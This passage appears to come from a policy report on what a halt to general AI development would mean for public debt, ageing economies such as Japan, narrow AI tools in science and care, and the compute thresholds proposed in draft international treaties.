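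Health and long-term care also cost more as the population ages and wages rise. The European Commission projected in 2024 that spending in the European Union on pensions, health, long-term care and education would rise from about 24% of GDP in 2022 to just under 26% in 2070. The projected rise is small largely because many governments have already passed laws that delay retirement or lower pensions relative to wages. Those governments will still have to keep to these laws when more of their voters are old.

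### How public debt grows

Public debt matters relative to the size of the economy. Each year, the ratio of debt to GDP changes by

(*r* − *g*) × debt ratio + primary deficit,

where *r* is the interest rate on the debt, *g* is the growth rate of the economy, and the primary deficit is the government's deficit before interest payments. Interest adds to the debt, while growth makes existing debt smaller relative to the economy. The difference *r* − *g* is the interest-growth gap.

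The table starts with debt at 100% of GDP and a primary deficit of 2% of GDP a year. It also shows how much the government would have to raise taxes or cut spending to stop the debt-to-GDP ratio from rising.

| Interest-growth gap | Debt after 30 years | Adjustment needed at the start | Adjustment needed after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 point | 126% of GDP | 1% of GDP | 0.7% of GDP |
| 0 | 160% | 2% | 2% |
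| +1 point | 204% | 3% | 4% |

If a halt lowered growth but left interest rates unchanged, a country would move down the table. Interest rates would probably fall too, since slow growth reduces the demand for capital. Japan's public debt is more than twice its GDP, and low interest rates have so far kept it affordable. If interest rates fell as much as growth, the gap between them would stay the same, and a halt would harm public finances mainly by widening the primary deficit.

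### The official American forecast

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) makes budget forecasts for the US Congress. CBO (2026) expects federal debt to rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 120% in 2036, above the record of 106% set in 1946. By 2056, debt would reach 175% of GDP and the yearly deficit would grow from 5.8% of GDP now to 9.1%, according to CRFB's *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO’s Long-Term Outlook*.

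Interest accounts for all of that increase in the deficit. The House Budget Committee (2026) reports that interest payments will rise from 3.3% to 6.9% of GDP, and from 19% to 37% of federal revenue. The primary deficit falls slightly, from 2.6% of GDP to about 2.2%. The debt equation roughly reproduces CBO's path to 175% if the primary deficit is 2.1% of GDP and the interest rate exceeds the growth rate by a quarter of a point.

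Ageing is still a large part of the problem. This year, Social Security (public pensions) and Medicare (public health insurance for older Americans) will cost 2.7% of GDP more than their payroll taxes and premiums bring in. AEI estimates that this shortfall will average 5.2% of GDP between 2047 and 2056. The primary deficit stays level in CBO's forecast because income tax revenue rises and other programmes shrink relative to the economy. If Congress does not let those programmes shrink, debt will grow faster than CBO expects.

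AI plays a small part in this forecast. CBO assumes that total factor productivity outside farming and government will grow by an average of 1.1% a year over the next 30 years (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026, *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*). It attributes 0.1 percentage points of that annual growth to AI over the coming decade, and has not published a figure for later years. The German development bank KfW (2026) notes that AI's contribution would make American GDP 1% higher by 2036.

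Other rich countries also face rising debt. The OECD expects debt in major economies to reach roughly 150% of GDP by 2036, and an OECD official told Reuters (2026) that an AI boom could lower that figure by about ten percentage points.

### Whether AI would stabilise the debt

Dynan and her co-authors, including a former CBO director, added faster AI-driven growth to the official forecast. The table combines results from their paper and their summary, *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*.

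| What AI does | Extra productivity growth per year | Federal debt in 2056 |
|---|---|---|
| No more than CBO assumes | none | 175% of GDP |
| Raises everyone's income in proportion | 0.5 points | 136% |
| Raises only the incomes of the richest fifth | 0.5 points | 126% |
| Destroys many jobs, with all gains going to owners of capital | 1 point | 126% |

Debt rises from 101% today in every row. It rises less when the gains go to the richest fifth, because they pay about 26% of their income in federal taxes, compared with about 21% for all households. If owners of capital receive all the gains, doubling the boost to growth does not make the rise any smaller, because their income is taxed at a rate more than 40% lower than the average for all income.

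The Budget Lab at Yale University found that debt would level off as a share of the economy in its most favourable scenario, where productivity grows quickly without mass unemployment, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that productivity growth of 2.5% a year would eventually reduce that share, but that spending on displaced workers could use up the gain. Third Way cites a Yale estimate that, after allowing for such spending, the 2035 deficit would be smaller by 0.8% of GDP.

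The same group later estimated that if workers received a smaller share of national income, federal revenue in 2030 would be only $216 billion higher, even with the economy growing by 3.3% a year. That is about a tenth of the deficit expected that year (Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026)).

Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) estimate in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could reduce the deficit from about 6% to 2% of GDP within ten years. But they think longer lives, job losses, lower taxes on capital, higher interest rates and a military AI race could offset more than half of this improvement. An earlier Brookings study, *The fiscal frontier* (2024), found that AI could make the 2044 deficit anywhere from 1% of GDP larger to 1.5% of GDP smaller.

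Two of the private economists in the Reuters report expected US debt to rise to about 120% of GDP over the next decade in their best-case forecasts, which is no better than CBO's ordinary forecast. Idanna Appio, a fund manager formerly at the New York Federal Reserve, said that "our fiscal problems are well beyond what productivity can fix" (Tuoi Tre News' *AI boom will be no free pass for debt-laden major economies*).

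None of these studies covers the explosive growth that some AI developers expect. If the economy suddenly grew by 10% a year while existing bonds still paid 2% above inflation, debt would fall from 100% to about 64% of GDP in six years, ignoring the primary deficit. In that case, a halt would forgo a solution to the debt problem. The studies do show that growth within the historical range probably would not be enough to solve it.

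### Why growth helps less than it seems to

Most of the 39-point reduction in Dynan and colleagues' first AI scenario, about 30 points, arises because spending on pensions and other programmes grows more slowly than the economy. Higher revenue accounts for only two points. The remaining seven are the combined effect of a larger economy, which shrinks existing debt relative to GDP, and higher interest rates, which make that debt more expensive.

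KfW's *The silent wager* (2026) puts more weight on revenue. Growth pushes people into higher tax brackets, so tax receipts rise faster than incomes. Dynan and colleagues include this effect, but on CBO's figures an extra half a percentage point of growth a year raises revenue by only 0.14% of GDP after three decades. KfW warns that governments might give the gain away in tax cuts.

They might do the same with the savings on spending. Over the past three decades or more, American defence spending and most benefits outside the large pension and health programmes have shown no trend relative to GDP. If Congress again lets them grow as fast as the economy, much of the 30-point gain will disappear. A richer country might well want better schools and more generous help for the poor, so this would not necessarily be a mistake, but it would leave the debt problem unsolved.

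Interest rates are another limit. CBO expects them to rise by about as much as productivity growth. If they did not rise, debt in the first AI scenario would be another 12 points lower by 2056. Capital from abroad might hold rates down, or spending on data centres and power stations might push them up further.

An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner argues that faster productivity growth would raise the deficit to 7.9% of GDP, instead of 7.2%, because health prices and interest rates would rise. Dynan and colleagues include higher interest rates, and health spending that grows with the economy after the first decade, yet still find that growth reduces debt. The Examiner piece is right that health prices and interest rates would rise, but its deficit estimate is probably too pessimistic.

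AI could also reduce the share of income that comes from wages, which are easier to tax than capital. The top US federal tax rate is 37% on wages but 23.8% on long-term capital gains. Korinek (2026), an economist who also advises Anthropic without pay, expects that governments will have to shift the main tax burden away from labour. Kenneth Rogoff, a Harvard economist, doubts that this will be easy, because capital can move abroad and its owners have political influence. In a 2025 column in Business Standard, he warned governments not to borrow more now in the belief that AI will make future generations rich enough to repay the debt. He expects AI to end slow growth eventually, but calls relying on it to solve budget problems "reckless".

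Longer lives could cost more than any of this. If people in the model country above lived to 85 instead of 80 and still retired at 65, the old-age dependency ratio would eventually reach 63 instead of 46, and pensions would cost 18.9% of GDP instead of 13.8%. Medicine that kept people healthy enough to work longer would avoid much of this expense. A halt that delayed such medicine would save the pension system money, but few people would count this as a benefit because the savings would come from earlier deaths.

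### What a halt would change

Nearly all the debt in CBO's forecast would accumulate with or without a halt. Dynan and colleagues' results imply that lowering annual growth by 0.1 percentage points for 30 years would add about eight percentage points of GDP to debt. CBO specifies its AI boost for only ten years, so removing it would probably add about five points, bringing debt in 2056 to 180% of GDP instead of 175%. The increase would probably be smaller under a plain freeze.

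The fiscal cost of a halt looks larger when the baseline includes faster AI-driven growth. Compared with the AI scenarios in the table, a halt would leave debt roughly 45 to 55 points higher in 2056. To prevent a 50-point increase, the government would have to raise taxes or cut spending by about 1.6% of GDP every year from the start. The fiscal cost is much smaller if Congress would have spent most of the gains from growth. Households would still lose the extra income, which would reach about 16% of GDP after 30 years if AI added half a point to growth each year.

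The collapse in AI investment would affect the budget sooner. If it reduced GDP by 1.8%, as the section on growth estimated for a complete stop, federal revenue would fall by about 0.3% of GDP while the slump lasted. Lower share prices would reduce revenue from capital gains taxes, and unemployment benefits would cost more. These losses would be small compared with the long-term shortfall, unless the government also had to rescue banks.

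CBO's forecast may be too optimistic about growth without AI. In the model from the section on research, technical progress slows from 1% a year to 0.4% over 50 years if the number of researchers stops growing. If productivity growth averages half a point less than CBO expects, and this raises debt by about as much as an extra half point would lower it, debt in 2056 would be around 215% of GDP. A halt would remove a possible remedy for this slowdown, though it would not cause it.

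### What it would take to balance the books

The next table gives rough estimates of the permanent tax rises or spending cuts that would keep American debt at 101% of GDP in 2056, if they began now.

| Situation | Debt in 2056 without adjustment | Adjustment needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI adds half a point of growth, shared proportionally | 136% of GDP | 1.1% of GDP |
| CBO's forecast | 175% | 2.4% |
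| Halt removes the AI growth in CBO's forecast | 180% | 2.5% |
| Halt, with productivity growth half a point below CBO's forecast | about 215% | 3.7% |

An adjustment of 2.5% of GDP would mean raising federal revenue by about a seventh, or cutting spending by an amount equal to nearly half of what the country spends on Social Security. If Congress waits until 2036, it will need an adjustment of about 3.6% of GDP to bring debt back to 101% of GDP by 2056, even on CBO's forecast.

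The columnist Allison Schrager wrote in The Korea Herald that AI is America's only hope, and estimated that the country needs growth of at least 2.5%, perhaps 3%. Calling AI the only hope is fair as a description of American politics, since neither party has a serious plan to reduce the debt, but the country could afford to raise taxes. Its taxes at all levels of government come to about a quarter of GDP, compared with an average of about a third in rich countries. France already collects more than 40%, so it would find a similar increase much harder and would probably have to rely on spending cuts.

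The countries with the lowest birth rates face a much larger bill. With one child per woman, the model country's dependency ratio eventually reaches 67, and pensions at 30% of output per worker would cost 20% of GDP, twice their present share. Few governments could raise taxes enough to cover that increase as well as higher health costs. Most would have to pay smaller pensions or make people retire later. Even fairly rapid growth would not prevent this if pensions kept pace with wages.

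### What happens if governments do not adjust

Social Security's retirement fund will run out in 2032. By law, the system could then pay only what its current revenue covered, which would immediately cut benefits by roughly a quarter. Congress would probably borrow to prevent this, so the immediate result would be more federal debt rather than lower benefits.

Borrowing gets more dangerous as debt rises. An interest rate one point higher eventually costs the government about 1% of GDP a year when debt is 101% of GDP, and 1.75% when debt is 175%. If investors doubt that a government will repay them, they demand higher rates, and the extra interest gives them more reason to doubt it. The Center for American Progress also points out that government borrowing uses money that could have financed new businesses, which lowers productivity and wages.

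A government that borrows in its own currency can always create the money to pay its lenders, so it is more likely to let inflation rise than to default. Inflation reduces the real value of old bonds, at the expense of bondholders and savers. But the US Treasury had to refinance about a third of its debt in 2025, and lenders who expect inflation will charge more for new loans. Inflation also does little to reduce the cost of pensions that rise with prices, or of care by nurses whose wages keep up, so it is a poor way to pay for ageing.

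Countries that cannot create their own money may have to default. In 2012, Greece imposed heavy losses on private lenders, and over several years it repeatedly cut pensions and public-sector wages. Those cuts came during a deep recession, when people were least able to bear them. A country that spread the same cuts over 20 years could give workers time to save more or plan to retire later.

Pringle (2026) reports that Phillip Swagel, the director of the Congressional Budget Office, expects the United States to avoid a debt crisis. Even without a crisis, interest and old-age benefits could gradually leave less money for other spending. Research is easy to cut because its benefits arrive late and few voters depend on it directly. Cutting it would be especially harmful during a halt, when both growth and AI safety would depend on human researchers.

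## Japan since 1990: slow growth and ageing without collapse

Japan has already lived through much of what opponents of a halt fear. In 1990 it had about 17 people aged 65 and over for every 100 of working age. The ratio is now about 50, and the IMF (2026) expects it to reach 53 by 2031. In the model country in the section on population, which has 1.5 children per woman, it never exceeds 46. Japan also has the largest public debt relative to GDP of any advanced economy.

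Japan has not collapsed. Since 1990, life expectancy has risen by more than five years, to 81.35 for men and 87.33 for women, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Average Life Expectancy Rises in 2025* (2026). Unemployment peaked at about 5.5% in 2002 and is now around 2.5%. Police recorded 2.85 million offences in 2002 and about 740,000 in 2024, although this is partly because there are fewer young people.

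Japan's output per person also grew, by 0.76% a year from 1991 to 2019, so its record is better evidence about slower growth than about decades without growth.

### Output per working-age adult

Most of Japan's apparent failure disappears when output is measured per working-age person, according to *The Wealth of Working Nations* (Fernández-Villaverde, Ventura and Yao, 2023). The paper compares the G7 countries and Spain from 1991 to 2019, dividing each country's output by its number of 15- to 64-year-olds. That number fell by 14% in Japan and rose by 29% in the United States. The table gives their yearly growth rates and the total growth these imply over 28 years.

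| | Japan, per year | United States, per year | Japan, total | United States, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.83% | 2.58% | 26% | 104% |
| Output per person | 0.76% | 1.63% | 24% | 57% |
| Output per working-age adult | 1.39% | 1.65% | 47% | 58% |
| Output per hour worked | 1.26% | 1.53% | 42% | 53% |
| Output per worker | 0.65% | 1.49% | 20% | 51% |

Total output grew 1.75 percentage points a year faster in the United States than in Japan. About half of that gap comes from faster American population growth, and another third from the falling working-age share of Japan's population. From 1998 to 2019, output per working-age adult grew slightly more in Japan than in the United States, by 31.9% against 29.5%. Starting in 1998 makes Japan's growth look stronger by comparison, because Japan was in recession that year while the United States was booming. It looks weaker if the comparison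 starts in 1991, when Japan was just past the peak of a financial bubble.

A more important weakness is that the measure includes the output of Japanese people over 65 who work but does not count them as working-age adults. About a quarter of people over 65 were working in 1991 and the same was true in 2019, but the number of people in that age group more than doubled, adding about five million older workers. When Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues extend working age to 69, Japan's growth on this measure drops to 1.21% a year and America's to 1.58%. They still consider the gap small. They also say that countries compare much the same way on output per worker. That is hard to accept for Japan, where output per worker grew less than half as fast as in the United States.

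Output per working-age adult is a good measure of how well an economy uses its workers, but output per person is closer to what people can consume, because retired people also have to live on what the country produces. The paper states that it makes no claim about welfare and that total output still matters for paying debts and pensions.

### The banking crisis and ageing

Japan's first slump came in the early 1990s, before its working-age population began to fall, so a shrinking workforce cannot have caused it. Share and land prices had collapsed, and banks that had lent against land kept lending to firms that could not repay them, because writing off the loans would have exposed the banks' own losses. Several large institutions failed in 1997 and 1998. Suicides rose by about a third in 1998 and stayed above 30,000 a year until 2011. For much of the next two decades prices fell or barely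 rose, which made old debts harder to repay and gave firms little reason to raise wages.

To see how much demographic change alone explains, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues use a textbook growth model in which technology improves at a constant rate and the working-age population follows the real data. Japan did worse than the model in the 1990s but caught up with it by 2019, which they interpret as a recovery from the crisis. But they had set the model's rate of technological improvement to match Japan's average growth over the whole period, so the model and the data were bound to end up close together.

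A comparison with American growth is a better guide to the lasting damage. If Japan's output per working-age adult had grown at the American rate, it would have been 7% higher by 2019. If the working-age share of the population had stayed at its 1991 level, output per person would have been about 19% higher. By this rough estimate, ageing reduced output per person more in the long run than the crisis and everything else that held down output per working-age adult.

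The fall in AI investment and share prices after a halt could start a banking crisis if banks had lent heavily to build data centres, though a halt would not cause one by itself. Japan's experience is a reason to make banks admit losses on these loans early.

### How Japan coped

The number of people with jobs in Japan rose by about 6% between 1991 and 2019, even as the number of working-age adults fell. Most of the increase came from women, whose employment rate rose from about 56% to 71%, and from the growing number of older workers. But hours per worker fell, so total hours worked dropped by 11%. Employment rates can't rise indefinitely, and Japanese women already work at a higher rate than women in many rich countries, which leaves less room for a similar increase in the next 30 years.

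In 2004, the government reformed public pensions so that benefits would adjust automatically. It capped contributions at 18.3% of wages, a level they reached in 2017. It also reduced the yearly increase in pensions by the rate at which the number of contributors falls, plus 0.3 percentage points for longer life expectancy. If prices and wages rise by 2% and the number of contributors falls by 0.5%, pensions rise by 1.2%. But the law does not let the adjustment reduce the cash amount of a pension, so it could not be applied while prices were falling. The government first used it in 2015. A country that copied the rule would have the same problem if inflation were very low during a halt.

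Care for frail old people used to fall mainly on wives, daughters and daughters-in-law. Since 2000, everyone aged 40 and over has had to pay into a long-term care insurance scheme. Local officials assess how much help a person needs. Most users pay a tenth of the price, and taxes cover about half of the rest. The scheme made it easier for women to keep their jobs, but its yearly cost has roughly tripled to more than ¥11 trillion.

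Cheap borrowing paid for much of the rest. The Bank of Japan, the central bank, held interest rates close to zero and became the largest buyer of government bonds. The Indian Express' *Debt to GDP Ratio by Country Rankings in 2026* (2026) reports that most of the debt is in yen and belongs to domestic investors, which reduces the danger of foreign lenders suddenly pulling out. Japan also earns a lot from its investments abroad. In 2025 it imported slightly more goods than it exported, but its current account, which includes investment income, had a surplus of 4.6% of GDP.

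More recently, Japan has turned to foreign workers. In October 2025 it had 2.57 million, just under 4% of all workers and 11.7% more than a year earlier. The number in medicine and welfare grew by 25.6% over the same year, as Jiji Press' *Foreign Workers in Japan Hit Record 2.57 M* (2026) reports.

### What the favourable reading leaves out

Japanese workers gained little from the growth in output per hour. Average real pay hardly rose between the early 1990s and the early 2020s, partly because many new jobs were part-time. It then fell for four years in a row, including by 1.3% in 2025, according to Reuters' *Japan’s Real Wages down Every Month in 2025* (2026). But in September 2026 real wages were 2.2% higher than a year earlier, the ninth monthly gain in a row (Reuters' *Japan’s real wages rise for ninth month in September, backing BOJ*). The Straits Times' *Japan’s nominal wages rise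 at fastest pace in about 30 years* (2026) attributes much of the rise in pay to labour shortages, which are also driving a record number of small firms into bankruptcy. A shrinking workforce can eventually raise wages, but in Japan this took about 25 years.

Japan has also lost ground in science and new industries. It ranked fourth in the world in heavily cited scientific papers around 2000 and 13th by the early 2020s. Its companies made about half of the world's semiconductors in the late 1980s and about a tenth by 2019. These declines have several causes, including stronger competition from China and South Korea, so they can't all be blamed on ageing. But they are a bad sign for a world that would have to rely on human researchers during a halt.

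National averages hide the losses outside the capital, where a town may no longer be able to staff its clinic or fill its school. Japan had about 18 million people in their twenties in the early 1970s and has about 11 million now. *How an Economy Shrinks in Space* (2026) finds that 34% of them live in the Tokyo area, up from about 20% in 1955, and that the area's net inflow of people in their twenties has nearly doubled since 2010. More people of this age leave Osaka and Nagoya, the next largest cities, than move there.

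### Interest rates return

In August 2025, Japan's government could borrow for ten years at 1.62%, then a 17-year high (The Nation's *Japan faces record 7 trillion baht debt repayment, straining fiscal capacity* (2025)). The ten-year yield passed 3% on 1 September 2026 for the first time since 1996 and reached 3.115% later that month (News On Japan's *Japan's Long-Term Interest Rate Climbs to 3.115%, Highest in 30 Years*). By 3 December it had eased to 2.77% (*Japan-Anleihen* (2026)).

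Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes Record 36 T. Yen for Debt-Servicing Costs* (2026) reported that the finance ministry planned to request ¥16.6 trillion for interest payments in the budget year that begins in April 2027, 27% more than in this year's initial budget. Those payments would equal roughly 2.5% of GDP. Higher interest rates raise the bill slowly because existing bonds keep their old rates until they mature. If the government paid 3% on its whole debt of 207% of GDP, interest would cost about 6% of GDP a year.

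Ageing only partly explains the rise in Japan's bond yields. *Japan’s Long-Term Interest Rates Hit 30-Year High of 3%* (2026) mentions rising social security costs, but also a food tax cut whose funding the government had not explained. Yields have risen across the G7 too. According to Newsbeast's *Το ΔΝΤ προβλέπει ταχεία μείωση του δημόσιου χρέους της Ελλάδας* (2026), the IMF attributes this to high debts, expensive oil, persistent inflation, demand for investment and the growth that investors expect from AI. A halt would remove that expected growth and might make Japan's debt cheaper to service.

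Japan's debt fell from 228% of GDP in 2022 to 207% in 2025, and the IMF's October forecast puts it at 189% in 2031. Nagahama (2026), in *International Comparison of Fiscal Outlooks for G7 Countries*, attributes the decline to inflation and nominal GDP growth. Some of that improvement came at households' expense, since the same inflation cut their real wages. The decline may be temporary. In April, the IMF expected the debt ratio to start rising again from 2035 as interest, health and care costs grow. AMRO, a research body that monitors East and Southeast Asian economies, expects the rise to begin in 2033 (*Debt Sustainability with Asset Pricing Extension*, 2026).

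### Whether a halted world could do the same

Japan aged while other countries kept developing new technology. Its firms could buy American software and foreign machinery, and in 2024 the country paid over ¥6 trillion more for digital services from abroad than it earned by selling its own to other countries. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues take technical progress as given and leave trade out of their model. Their results therefore show that a country with fewer workers can keep growing if technology keeps improving, but they don't show that technology will keep improving when every country has fewer workers.

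Japan was closer to decline than its stability suggests. Between 1991 and 2019, ageing and shorter working hours reduced annual growth in output per person by about half a percentage point, after accounting for the gain from higher employment. The next table holds that loss constant and varies only the growth of output per hour.

| Growth in output per hour | Growth in output per person | Change over 28 years |
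|---|---|---|
| 1.26% a year, as in Japan | 0.76% a year | +24% |
| 0.9% | 0.4% | +12% |
| 0.5% | 0 | none |
| 0 | −0.5% | −13% |

If all technical progress stopped worldwide, a country ageing like Japan would be in the last row once investment had adjusted. A halt on general AI alone would be milder, because other technologies would keep improving. In the earlier example with a constant number of researchers, growth in output per hour would slow from about 1.5% a year to 0.6% over 50 years, allowing for lower investment. At the start of the halt, a country ageing like Japan would then grow a little faster than Japan did. By the end, it would be close to stagnation unless its population had stopped ageing.

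Some of Japan's other advantages would also be weaker if every country slowed down. Not every country can be a net lender, and foreign investments would earn less. Export markets would grow more slowly, and firms that supply the AI industry would start losing business at once. Japan's exports rose by 20.5% in the year to October 2026, and its exports of chip-making equipment rose by almost 50%, according to an earlier *Japan-Anleihen* article (2026). Low interest rates are the advantage most likely to survive, because slow growth tends to lower them.

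Italy had the same access to foreign technology as Japan, and its working-age population fell by only 2% between 1991 and 2019, yet its output per person shrank by 0.36% a year from 2008 to 2019. Access to advancing technology was therefore not enough to produce growth. Italy's government, courts and hospitals kept working through those 11 years, which is better evidence than Japan's record that a rich country can endure a decade without growth. Neither country has had to endure 50 years without growth, or to go without it while all its trading partners did too.

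## What narrow AI and limited computing power would still allow

During a halt, ageing countries could still adopt new narrow AI. If specialised systems can deliver most of the benefits people hope to get from general AI, a halt would do little harm to medicine, science and elderly care. The harm depends on what these systems can do and how tightly the halt limits computing power.

### Tool AI and specialised services

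Aguirre's version of this argument relies on "tool AI", which people use and control. In *Keep The Future Human*, he argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and capability. Systems with only one of these properties, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, are fairly easy to manage, while those with two are more useful but riskier. He would allow general systems at human level but not above it, and would let developers combine limited components into a larger system that people can inspect.

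A halt at today's level would forbid much of this. Aguirre's claim that people may lose "surprisingly little" therefore applies to a milder policy that would let companies keep improving general systems for some time.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) described a different route to the same benefits. He argued that advanced AI could be a large collection of services rather than a single mind with its own goals. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as something that "delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". One service might translate documents and another might design circuits.

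Drexler's idea of AI as a collection of services does not fit a halt well, because AI research is itself one of the services, as he repeats in *Reframing superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. If machines keep developing new services until they cover nearly every task, the collection amounts to general AI, which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is meant to prevent. Under a halt, people would have to add new services themselves, one task at a time.

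*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argues that Drexler neglected foundation models, large models that companies train on broad data and then adapt to particular jobs. Many specialised tools are now built this way, so they would improve more slowly if the underlying models stopped improving.

### What narrow systems have delivered

Narrow AI has been most successful at predicting the shapes of proteins. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In a 2020 blind test, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes about as accurately as experiments could measure them. DeepMind has since published more than 200 million predicted shapes, roughly a thousand times as many as laboratories had determined.

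Weather forecasting has also improved quickly. Lam and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that DeepMind's GraphCast beat the leading European physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute. The European forecasting centre began regularly using its own AI model in February 2025. But these models learn from records of past weather that physics simulations helped to reconstruct, and forecasters still need large conventional computers to work out the atmosphere's starting state for each forecast.

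The results in materials science are less clear. In 2023, DeepMind's GNoME predicted about 380,000 new stable crystals, and by then other laboratories had independently made 736 of its predicted structures. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Even when a crystal is predicted to be stable, engineers still have to work out how to make it cheaply and what to use it for.

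In drug development, trials matter more than the number of candidates. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) counted AI-discovered molecules that had completed trials. In phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 succeeded, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, which looks for signs that a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the same as for other drugs. If both rates held in larger samples, a drug entering trials would have about twice the usual chance of approval.

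Later results are mixed. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal lung disease. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20. Only 18 patients received that dose. That year, the company Recursion dropped a drug for a brain disorder when early signs of benefit disappeared in longer follow-up. Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib succeeded in phase 3 trials in late 2025, but its designers relied heavily on physics simulations as well as machine learning.

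AI can shorten the search for a candidate drug, but patients still have to take it for months or years before anyone knows whether it works. General AI would face the same delay unless it could predict trial results, so a halt might slow medical progress only slightly in its first decade.

Narrow AI can also reduce the need for scarce workers. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI-assisted mammogram screening cut radiologists' reading work by 44% and found 29% more cancers. Such gains depend on how doctors use the tool. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes a study in which radiologists became less accurate when using a diagnostic program, even though the program alone did better than two-thirds of them.

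Robots are common in factories but rare in care. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, more than half of them in China. Japan has spent years promoting robots for elderly care, yet only about a tenth of the more than 9,000 care institutions surveyed there in 2019 had introduced one. The anthropologist James Wright watched a Japanese nursing home try out three kinds of robot and found that they made extra work for the staff. Karen Eggleston and colleagues found that Japanese nursing homes with robots kept staff more easily and employed more carers than those without.

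Narrow AI works best with many past examples and a clear test of whether an answer is right. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had collected over 50 years. Nobody has comparable records of successful treatments for ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's patients have lost and restoring worn joints to a youthful condition. Specialised tools might help with parts of such work, but people would have to plan it, run the experiments and decide what the results meant.

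### When general models do the science

General models can quickly overtake specialised ones, as happened in mathematics. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of six problems, enough for a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems needed up to three days for one of them. A year later, a version of DeepMind's general model Gemini solved five of six, working in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit of four and a half hours.

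The 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 also came from a general model. According to The Next Web, they include a claimed proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous unsolved problem in geometry. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors. People still have to judge whether a theorem was worth proving after software has checked the proof.

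The enzyme system that Anthropic said Claude helped discover is weaker evidence. The Copenhagen group says it had already shared its findings with Claude, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much the model added. A general model may have found something new, or it may have helped one group reach a conclusion that another was close to.

General models matter for robots. OpenVLA, a 2024 system for controlling robot arms, is a general language model trained further on 970,000 recorded robot movements. A robot needs some general knowledge to follow a nurse's spoken instructions and recognise unfamiliar objects. If care robots depend on better general models, the narrow tools that a halt allows will not solve the shortage of carers.

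These examples do not show that a plain freeze would take existing general models away from scientists. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* confirms that people could keep using models trained before the treaty, however large. Scientists would instead go without later models. If a halt had begun in the summer of 2024, mathematicians would have kept AlphaProof but would not have had the model behind the 722 manuscripts.

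*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an older and stricter draft, would prohibit even possessing or using systems above its limit. Scientists could lose general models they already rely on, depending on where governments set that limit.

### Whether the law can separate narrow from general

Scher and colleagues mainly separate narrow from general AI by task. They would permit and encourage work on drug discovery, materials, climate models and robots for specific jobs, provided it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". Regulators could easily classify a weather model under this rule. But the draft treaty also gives "scientific discovery" as an example of a specific application, and a system that is good at discovery in many fields is close to what the treaty is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad, and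 want to make clear that it does not cover spellcheckers.

Training data is another way to tell whether a model is narrow. A model trained only on protein sequences cannot write software or plan a cyberattack. Similarly, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. They give weather modelling as an example of a narrow task outside this category.

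A model's training data would not always show whether it should be allowed. A medical assistant has to understand ordinary language, and a model trained on enough text to do so will learn much else. Narrow models can also be dangerous in their own field. In 2023, an American executive order required developers to report general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because of the risk of biological weapons. President Trump revoked the order in 2025.

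Computing power is the easiest of the three to measure. The usual unit is the *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Developers can estimate the total before training begins, and outsiders can check it by monitoring the chips. MIRI would prefer to limit what an AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict that.

A *compute threshold* also doesn't measure how general a model is. It treats a protein model and a chatbot alike if they took the same amount of computing to train. An article listed on LawAI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* calls a related failure the "governance misspecification problem", in which a rule uses a convenient measure in place of its real aim and the measure later stops tracking that aim.

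Combining these tests would work for most scientific models. A model trained only on weather records or protein sequences could have a high computing limit, with separate safeguards for dangerous biology. Models trained on large amounts of ordinary language would be much harder to classify, and they include many of the tools that doctors, teachers and care robots would need.

### The limits in the draft treaty

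The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted divides training runs by size:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must hand over their training code and give inspectors access to their data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and it may use only methods on an official list.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is forbidden unless officials grant an exemption.
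- For models that existed before the treaty, further training above 10²³ FLOP is forbidden.

MIRI estimates that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, used about three times that much computing.

Other proposals set very different limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposals with thresholds from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. *Taking control* (2023) also recommends a moratorium at 10²⁴ FLOP and argues that the vast majority of AI development needs far less. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a plan by Bilge that would forbid training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and reserve everything above 10²³ for a joint international laboratory. Aguirre proposes the highest cap, 10²⁷ FLOP with compulsory reporting from 10²⁵, in Keep The Future Human's *How to not build AGI*.

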